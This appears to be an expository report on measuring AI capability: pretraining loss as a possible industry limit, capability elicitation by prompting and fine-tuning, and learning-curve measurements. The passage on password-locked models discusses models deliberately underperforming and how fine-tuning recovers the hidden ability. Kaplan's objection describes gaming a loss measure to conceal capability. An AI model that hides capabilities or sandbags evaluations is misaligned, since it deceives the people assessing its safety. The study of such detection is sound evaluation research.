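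According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team reasoned similarly and linked compression to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours the shortest programs able to reproduce the data. Legg and Hutter's formal definition of intelligence also favours short programs. The argument works only for unseen text, since a model can also compress a text by memorising it.

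Because the loss is an average, it can barely change when a model gains an important ability. Suppose one token in a thousand requires careful reasoning, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer there from 1 to 90 per cent. Its loss falls by only (ln 0.90 − ln 0.01)/1,000, or 0.0045. A model could get about the same improvement by making one token in twenty 10 per cent more probable, perhaps by learning how a company names its files. A small drop in loss is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has gained an important ability.

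### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, the test text has been internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training. It measures the loss of the base model, before any later training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a few of the figures Pachocki published, and the perplexities below are derived from them.

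| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

A million tokens of this code would compress to about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 and 137 kilobytes at 0.76.

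Loss fell very unevenly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

Pachocki also thinks that AI could bring many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. The curve gives limited support for such forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People marked the mathematics results on the curve only after AI had achieved them. The model at 0.76 also benefited from training and reasoning beyond its pretraining, so its loss alone does not explain what it did.

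Still, loss has several advantages as a shared measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. Nobody has to guess which skills to test. Loss is also available early. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A new base model might fail an ordinary exam because it does not reliably answer questions, but an unusually low loss would already show that it had learned a lot.

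Pachocki wants companies to set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He published OpenAI's figures to begin this process, although competitors can also use them to judge the company's progress.

### The acceleration in 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plots the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

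The rate affects how much warning anyone would have. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range of 0.68 to 0.70 would take about three to four years at the slower rate and five or six months at the faster one.

The factor of seven is uncertain. METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll. The faster trend is based entirely on models released within a single year. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The blog expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis, which would help show whether OpenAI found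 better methods or just used more computation.

The bend in the curve also has a fairly mundane possible explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. In March 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model known as Spud as two years of research coming together at once, and its date matches the bend. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for another very large training run, and thinks METR should have treated this account as the default hypothesis.

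If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide than either of METR's trend lines. Loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4, in March 2023, to 0.76 for a model in 2026, or about 0.04 to 0.05 a year. That is around twice METR's earlier rate and at most about a third of its later one. It seems plausible that pretraining was catching up after a bad period, but there could also have been a lasting increase in how fast it improves. Results from a few more models should help separate the two effects.

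Measures of capability did not speed up at the same time. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own METR Capability Index. The Epoch index had already begun rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports, three METR researchers suggest this is because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Base-model loss measures only the immediate guess about the next token, while both indices let models write as much as they need.

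If that explanation is right, OpenAI's models improved first by making better use of long answers and later by making better immediate guesses, so their overall ability could rise steadily throughout. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the figures Anthropic published a day earlier.

### What later training adds

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. METR thinks this curve also steepened in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

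Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. To show how much this matters, he compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both this index and Epoch AI's. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports the numbers.

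| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed, so loss alone would not have revealed the arrival of reasoning models. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Loss does track the index between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which both answer without the long reasoning that o1 and o3 use. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss of the two and scores 10 points higher. Comparing models by loss therefore seems misleading unless their later training is similar.

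Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much capability loss misses. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date:

index score = constant − b × loss + 6.9 × years

The positive number b is the gain in score for each unit decrease in loss. Two models with the same loss, released a year apart, should differ by about 6.9 points. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so 6.9/13.3, or 52 per cent, of the improvement was not due to lower loss (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent).

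The formula explains 90 per cent of the variation in these models' scores, but 19 models over 18 months is a small sample. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading private models, particularly if a cap on loss pushed developers to improve everything else. If it does, capping loss would at best halve the pace of progress, and a tester who relied on loss alone would miss about half of the progress.

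Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the measured loss by arranging the training or formatting the test differently. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. A developer could raise the loss more subtly by making the model give the right token a probability 150 times too low at one position in a hundred. The loss would rise by ln(150)/100, or 0.05, which is about a third of a year's progress at METR's faster rate, and the model might be no worse at its work. A developer under a limit would have a reason to hide a capability from the measure in this way.

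Finally, a limit on pretraining could push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Kaplan suggests that regulatory scrutiny might deter companies from gaming the measure, and that outside testers and evaluators placed inside the companies could help. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

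These objections weaken the case for using loss as a limit more than the case for using it as evidence. A company that publishes its losses voluntarily has less reason to distort them than one that must stop at a certain loss. The omission of later training is a problem for both uses.

### Why the companies' losses are not comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. Some code is much more predictable than other code, so a loss of 0.8 on one company's files could be a better or worse result than 0.8 on the other's. Kaplan says only the slopes can be compared. Even that comparison is rough, because one set of files may contain more of the patterns that models are currently learning.

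Models also divide text into tokens differently. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) objects that vocabulary size alone can change the figure for equally capable models. Suppose two models give a 1,000-character text the same total probability, so the sum of −ln p is 200 for both. The first model's tokeniser, the program that splits up the text, produces 250 tokens, and the second's produces 200.

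| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| **Tokens** | 250 | 200 |
| **Loss per token** | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **Loss per character** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second model looks worse per token although it predicts the text equally well. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference.

This might affect OpenAI's curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokeniser, and GPT-4o used a newer one with a larger vocabulary. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. If the newer tokeniser needed, say, 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, a loss of 0.904 on the new scale would equal about 0.859 on the old one. Part of the flat stretch after GPT-4, and part of the contrast with 2026, would then be an artefact of the tokeniser change.

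Calculating each model's loss per character on the same held-out text would deal with both problems. Somebody would have to write or collect the text after every model's training data ended and keep it private, and each company would have to run its base model on it or let an outside tester do so. Ivanov did much of this for the open models, using web pages, code and miscellaneous text dated after all their cut-offs and correcting for their tokenisers.

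Ivanov's results also help answer another of Ord's objections, that recent models have an advantage on OpenAI's test because they train on more code. Losses on the three mixtures of text correlated strongly, and the 52 per cent figure hardly changed between them. Results on single datasets agreed less well, which is a good reason to use a varied text instead of one company's files. But a common text would not capture gains from later training, and a developer could still deliberately raise a model's loss.

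### Learners that do not predict text

Ranking all known learners by their loss on text would put people below language models that are far less able to learn a job. In a guessing game devised by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, a player sees the beginning of a passage and guesses what comes next. A commenter in *the slogan strikes again* points out that language models already far outperform the best human players, yet still considers people much more generally intelligent.

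The comparison is unfair because pretraining rewards a language model for predicting the exact next token, while a person usually reads for meaning and has no reason to estimate whether an author will write "big" or "large". The same problem would affect any learner with other goals. Even if someone could calculate a loss on English text for AlphaZero, which outputs moves, that loss would not measure how quickly it learns board games. The learner that Byrnes expects, which does not imitate human writing, might also score very badly on this measure until it had read a great deal.

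Compression also depends on how quickly a system learns, which the published figures don't show because they give only the loss at the end of training. Suppose two systems start with no knowledge and read the same 1,000 tokens, learning as they go. One has a loss of 3 per token for the first 100 tokens and 1 after that. The other takes 500 tokens to improve from 3 to 1. Both finish with a loss of 1, but the fast learner's total is 100 × 3 + 900 × 1 = 1,200, while the slow learner's is 500 × 3 + 500 × 1 = 2,000.

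That total is the length of the compressed message when the receiver has to learn along with the sender. Unlike the final loss, it reflects how efficiently a system learns, so it comes closer to what Chollet wanted to measure. It could also work for systems that predict video, sensor readings or the next state of a game, as long as they produce probabilities. To test general learning this way, a tester would need data from several unrelated sources, all of it new to the systems, and would have to record the loss from the first token onwards.

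## Capabilities found after training: cases and elicitation experiments

A low prediction loss shows that a base model has learned a lot, but not what it can do. People have usually found that out by experimenting with the trained model, and some of the biggest discoveries required no further training.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained only to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 could also answer questions, summarise and translate when given a suitable prompt, though less well than specialised systems. The gap could be very large. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-2 scored 4 per cent on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-2 was too inaccurate to use as a question-answering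 system, but its few correct answers mattered to anyone looking for general learning capability, because it had not been trained to answer questions.

Brown and colleagues then built GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters, and tested it on over two dozen datasets without changing its parameters between tasks. They ran each test with only an instruction, with one worked example, and with as many examples as fit in the input, usually 10 to 100. The DROP and CoQA scores below measure overlap with the right answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

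| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DROP** (calculations based on a passage) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| **Natural Questions** | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| **CoQA** (questions in a conversation) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| **TriviaQA** | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| **LAMBADA** (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |

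GPT-3 looked mediocre on SuperGLUE, a popular collection of eight language tasks. It scored 71.8, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. One task was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than guessing with any of the prompt phrasings Brown and colleagues tried.

The same results look better as evidence about learning. BERT-Large, a much smaller model, scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE after training on 125,000 examples of the tasks. GPT-3 passed that score with fewer than eight examples per task. The comparison favors GPT-3, which had already trained on 300 billion tokens. Still, GPT-3 could use a few examples to perform many kinds of task with a single set of parameters. Brown and colleagues also found that larger models tended to benefit more from examples. That trend, which no single score can show, was probably the best early sign of general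 learning capability in the paper.

Some of the benefit of giving GPT-3 examples came from showing it the answer format, not from learning. A passage in LAMBADA can continue in many sensible ways, and the prompt did not make clear that the answer had to be exactly one word until it included several examples with one word missing. Brown and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from its examples or recognised tasks from pretraining.

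### Asking for intermediate steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Their arithmetic prompts usually contained eight worked examples, each with the reasoning written out before the answer. In one test question, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. After examples with bare answers, the model answered 27. After examples with reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the score of Google's largest PaLM model rose from 17.9 per cent with bare answers to 56.9 per cent with reasoning. The previous record was 55 per cent, set by a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for these problems.

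Kojima (2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*) got much of this gain without examples by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step". *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search for still better wordings. All three papers include results for the same OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. MultiArith, the other test in the table, consists of multi-step word problems.

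| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% | – |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Best wording from the automatic search | 82.0% | 43.0% |
| Worked examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 91.7% | 46.9% |

Kojima's sentence contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have had whatever it used to solve the extra problems. This is about as clear a case of a missed capability as anyone has found. The reasoning examples used by Wei and colleagues could not supply a skill that a small model lacked. When the team gave them to the smallest PaLM model, its GSM8K score fell slightly, from 4.9 to 4.1 per cent.

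Wei and colleagues also tested why the method worked, using LaMDA, another Google model. It scored 6.5 per cent on GSM8K with plain examples and 14.3 per cent when the examples included reasoning. To check whether the extra words helped only by giving the model more computation, they had it write a row of dots before answering, and it scored 6.4 per cent. To check whether the reasoning helped by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, they moved the reasoning after the answer, and it scored 6.1 per cent. When the model wrote only an equation before answering, it scored 5.4 per cent. The gain seems to have depended on working through the problem in words before answering, which the usual way of testing had prevented.

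### Four thousand open problems

The benchmarks developers used for mathematics quickly became obsolete. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes someone at OpenAI on the sequence. AI companies were still reporting GSM8K scores in 2024. Models then reached the top of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and of AIME, a harder contest with numerical answers. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs that can run to several pages. AI systems had failed "spectacularly" at these until that year, according to Scientific American. The result surprised even many researchers at OpenAI.

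The benchmarks showed that models were improving fast at problems with known solutions, but not whether a model could do research. A system that can prove new theorems would be expected to get a perfect score on AIME, but so would one that can only recombine familiar techniques for a few lines.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians chose ten problems from their own unpublished work, called them First Proof, and gave AI developers a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the problems require complete arguments in specialised fields and that only experts can readily judge them. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model probably solved at least five. OpenAI initially counted six but later retracted one.

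In May another unreleased model resolved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had been trying the model on a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, it was a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in the summer, with solutions that took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens to find. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them.

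The October release did include that information. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups. Each of the 372 results either settles an open problem or makes substantial progress on one, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium product.

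This case differs from step-by-step prompting because the ability was easy to bring out without a clever prompt. Earlier tests had not been hard enough to require it. The number of problems in the test also mattered. If each result corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of the list. A tester who drew ten problems from it at random would have had a 38 per cent chance of seeing no successes (0.907¹⁰), and might have concluded that the model could not do research. With 30 problems, that chance falls to about 5 per cent.

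The failures matter less than novelty for judging whether the ability exists. A valid proof of an open theorem is still valid even if the model failed on ten others, although predicting its next attempt requires the success rate. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers had to take back their claim that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems, because it had only found solutions already in print, a useful skill but a different one from solving the problems itself.

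The results are weaker evidence of an ability to learn, because models' training covers mathematics so well. But the episode does show that a nearly perfect score on the hardest popular benchmark can leave a very wide range of ability unmeasured.

### Measuring the gain from elicitation

An elicitation experiment keeps the model fixed, changes one part of the elicitation method, such as the prompt or the amount of computation, and measures how much the score changes.

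Changing one thing at a time also helps to identify the obstacle. Wei and colleagues took the reasoning that models had already written and used a program to redo the arithmetic. On a set of fairly easy word problems, this raised the accuracy of UL2, a small model, from 19.1 to 42.7 per cent, so many of its wrong answers had come from arithmetic errors in otherwise sound reasoning. PaLM gained only 0.2 percentage points on the same problems and 1.7 on GSM8K, so most of its remaining mistakes had other causes.

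Extra computation often means extra attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. This helps only if a person or program can recognise the right answer, as proof-checking software does in mathematics.

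Gains on different tests are hard to compare, since ten points on one may be worth more than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a better model that gets the same score without the help. For example, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored 29.9 per cent on GSM8K with reasoning examples, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored 17.9 per cent without them. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much computation to train. The examples were therefore worth at least a ninefold increase in training computation.

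| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | About 2 on two tests, over 26 on SuperGLUE | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | About 10 times |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | None |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 200 times |

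Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and those that required fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training computation. They ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure, though they trust the general picture. A gain of 20 on one test does not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computation, because more pretraining helps with almost everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps with fewer tasks. The method fails when the model scores zero without help, because there may be no amount of extra training that would give a plain language model the ability to, say, operate laboratory equipment. Some of the most important discoveries about what models can do therefore cannot be measured on this scale.

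These figures describe models from 2020 to 2023. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompts in somewhat newer models, and reasoning models now write out their steps unprompted. Recent large gains have come from other changes, such as the memory settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The closest recent equivalent to a general figure is Ivanov's estimate that about half of open models' progress did not come from lower prediction loss. That half includes gains from heavy reinforcement learning as well as from better use of what the models already knew, so it is an upper estimate of what elicitation contributed.

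### Light fine-tuning as a test

Prompts reveal a capability only if somebody thinks of the right one. Fine-tuning on a few examples of good work avoids this problem because training finds the necessary adjustment automatically. A model may also underperform on purpose, and fine-tuning can sometimes overcome this when prompts do not.

To test how well fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability, researchers need models that they know have one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore it completely. Training on one locked task could also unlock others, even some with a different password. When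 they had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked, but less dependably.

That last result is worrying for very capable models, since nobody can demonstrate a skill that no person has. It is also unclear how closely a password-locked ability resembles one that a model fails to show for ordinary reasons. In *The Elicitation Game*, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built locks that were harder to break. Good prompts still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it for writing code. They recommend fine-tuning wherever a tester has the access to do it.

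Light fine-tuning may also help predict abilities that a model does not yet have. On some tests, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then improve quickly. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that after fine-tuning on the task, this improvement begins at a smaller model size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with 1 billion parameters rises above chance after 10,000 training examples, one with 3 billion after 1,000, and one with 9 billion after 100. If the pattern continues, a model with 27 billion should need about ten examples, few enough for a tester to put in the prompt.

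Snell and colleagues fitted a more careful version of this curve to small models on four standard benchmarks, including GSM8K. In some cases they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would score above chance. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much computation as GPT-3.5, so a fourfold range would not have covered the step between them. Still, few other methods give any information about an ability while the score is at chance.

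Heavier training raises the same question about what the model could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. Their models predate the mathematics results of 2026, and much longer training may well do more than that. Measuring how often the base model succeeds in many attempts is still a useful first check on whether training added an ability or only made it dependable.

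### When 50 examples raise a score from 5 to 70 per cent

Suppose a model scores 5 per cent on a test, a tester fine-tunes it on 50 examples, and it then scores 70 per cent on new questions. The model may have had the ability before the fine-tuning, or it may have learned it from the examples.

A good first test is to have the model attempt each question repeatedly before the fine-tuning. A model that scores 5 per cent on a single attempt might have a one-in-twenty chance on every question. In that case, 20 attempts would produce a right answer to about 64 per cent of them, which suggests an ability that was present but unreliable. If it instead always solves the same few easy questions and never the rest, 20 attempts would still give 5 per cent. This test works only when the answers are hard to guess, because 20 random guesses at a four-option multiple-choice question would almost always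 include the right one.

The tester can also change what the examples contain. Suppose the test asks for translations into Italian. If 50 examples cover only 40 of the 100 words on the test and the model gets nearly all 100 right, it must have known Italian already, and the examples only showed it what to do. If the tester had just invented the language, the model could learn the 40 words from the examples but would have no way of knowing the other 60.

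| Check | Expected if the ability was latent | Expected if the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts before fine-tuning | Right answers to many questions | Few or none |
| Fine-tuning on the same format but another subject | Most of the gain | Little gain |
| Increasing the number of examples | Score levels off after a handful | Score keeps rising as they cover more |
| Questions the examples do not cover | Similar improvement | Little, unless a rule connects them |

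The exception in the last row matters because a good learner can work out from ten words that the made-up language forms every plural by repeating the first syllable, then apply that rule to words it has never seen in the plural. Its results would look much like those of a model that already knew the rule. The safest evidence of new learning therefore comes from rules invented after the model's training has ended and checked against existing languages or puzzles.

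Many real cases fall between the two. A model that learns one company's accounting codes from 50 invoices already knew what an invoice is, how sums work and what accountants usually care about. In Chollet's terms, it started with large priors, so its learning deserves less credit than if it had started with none. It will also learn the next company's codes quickly, which may be most of what an employer cares about.

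If a model scored 5 per cent on a test and then reached 70 per cent after 50 examples, the first score would be misleading whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the examples. The test would have missed either a latent skill or how close the model was to acquiring one, and fast learning is itself evidence of general learning capability. A second system that needed 5,000 examples to make the same gain would have had the same first score but one hundredth of the efficiency on that task.

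Fast learning on one task shows only that the model learns that kind of task quickly. To test for general learning, a tester would repeat the experiment on several unrelated tasks, with new material and the same number of examples each time, and compare the learning curves with those of other systems. If a stronger model supplied the examples, as it did for Qwen in the Continual-ARC experiments, the improvement is partly due to the stronger model. Learning from examples drawn from the tested model's own attempts would be better evidence that it can learn without such help.

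### Why elicitation gives only a lower bound

However many methods a tester tries, the result has the same form:

what the model can do ≥ the best score from any method tried

The next elicitation method may do better, as happened in 2022. If ten more prompts and three more tools don't improve the results, the model is more likely to be near its limit, but all of these attempts may share the same flaw. If a system keeps learning in use, even a correct estimate of its limit will soon be out of date.

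The best score is a lower bound on what the model can do only if luck hasn't inflated it. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate with each prompt is 50 per cent. If luck varied independently between prompts, the best would score about 61 per cent. Scoring the winning prompt again on fresh questions removes this error. A score after fine-tuning is a lower bound only on what the model can do with that training, which may be more than it could do before.

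Nobody can measure how far a model's test results fall below its true limit, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures well before a model tests at the level they consider dangerous. It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be. When Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, it failed with the best prompts two of them could write but succeeded perfectly with a prompt written by a third.

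## Measurements of the learning process and its internal mechanisms

Even the best elicitation measures a system at only one point in its development. Whoever trains the system can also measure how fast it improves, and anyone with access to its parameters can look for the parts that do the learning.

### Why the rate of learning matters

As a system trains on more examples, its error often falls roughly as a power law:

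error = a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training examples, a sets the overall level of error, and b sets how steeply the error falls. Suppose a specialised system's error on some task is 0.6 × n^(−0.10), and a general learner's is 3.0 × n^(−0.25).

| Training examples | Specialised system's error | General learner's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| about 46,000 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
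| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.095 |

The specialised system starts ahead because its designers built in knowledge of the task, which the general learner has to learn from examples. A tester who compared the two at 1,000 examples would probably discard the general learner. But a tenfold increase in examples cuts the general learner's error by 44 per cent and the specialised system's by only 21 per cent. If both power laws hold, measurements at 1,000 and 10,000 examples are enough to predict that the curves will cross. They meet where n^0.15 = 3.0/0.6 = 5, so n = 5^(1/0.15), or about 46,000 examples.

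The tester can be much more confident that the curves will cross than about where they will cross. If the tester knows the exact errors at 1,000 examples but knows only that the general learner's exponent is between 0.22 and 0.28, the crossing could be anywhere from about 24,000 to 119,000 examples. The curves might also never cross, for example if something kept the general learner's error from falling below 0.25.

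The slope also depends on what the system is learning. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on text from a series of increasingly simple language models, and the exponents changed steadily as the text became simpler. Slopes are therefore comparable only between systems that learn from the same material. A steep slope on one task could also come from a design that happens to suit that task, so evidence of general learning would need steep slopes on several unrelated tasks.

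### Do small experiments predict large ones?

Training a large system is expensive, so researchers usually compare new designs at a small scale and hope the ranking holds at larger scales. The best-studied case is the transformer's lead over the LSTM.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers and LSTMs on the same text and plotted their prediction loss against their number of parameters. The transformers' loss fell by about 5 per cent with each doubling of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage just as well, but could not match the transformers on later tokens. The transformers' advantage therefore came from using earlier text in the passage, which is a form of in-context learning. A comparison on very short passages would not have shown this advantage.

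Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gap between LSTMs and transformers grows with computation, using small models with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the computation used for notable models in 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. That is a very long extrapolation from tiny models, and they acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTM. They also suggest that an algorithm might do worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale, in which case small experiments would lead researchers to reject it.

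Some evidence suggests that rankings do change. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten designs, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. One design was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had found. The table shows how the fine-tuned models scored on SuperGLUE, the collection of language tasks on which GPT-3 had looked mediocre.

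| Size | Plain transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| **Tiny** | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| **Small** | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| **Base** | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| **Large** | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| **XL** | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer led by less than one point at the two smallest sizes, and its small version had about a third more parameters, so it and the plain transformer may have been equal there. The plain transformer's lead at larger sizes is clearer. In general, the plain transformer improved most steeply with computation, although it was not always the best design at a given size.

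Tay and colleagues also found that designs with the same prediction loss could perform very differently after fine-tuning. A plain transformer, a Funnel Transformer (which shortens the input as it passes through the network) and an MLP-Mixer (which replaces part of attention with a simpler way of mixing tokens) each had a loss of 1.61, but their SuperGLUE scores were 78.3, 68.0 and 58.9, respectively. A loss curve alone, such as the one OpenAI published, would not have shown which design could best learn the new tasks.

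### Small tasks that isolate one function

Instead of training a small language model on ordinary text, a researcher can train it on artificial tasks that each require a single function. Three common kinds are:

- **Recall.** The model sees pairs such as "k 4, m 7, p 2", followed by "m", and has to answer "7". The pairs change with every sequence, so memorising them does not help.
- **Selective copying.** The model sees a few letters scattered among filler symbols and has to reproduce the letters in order.
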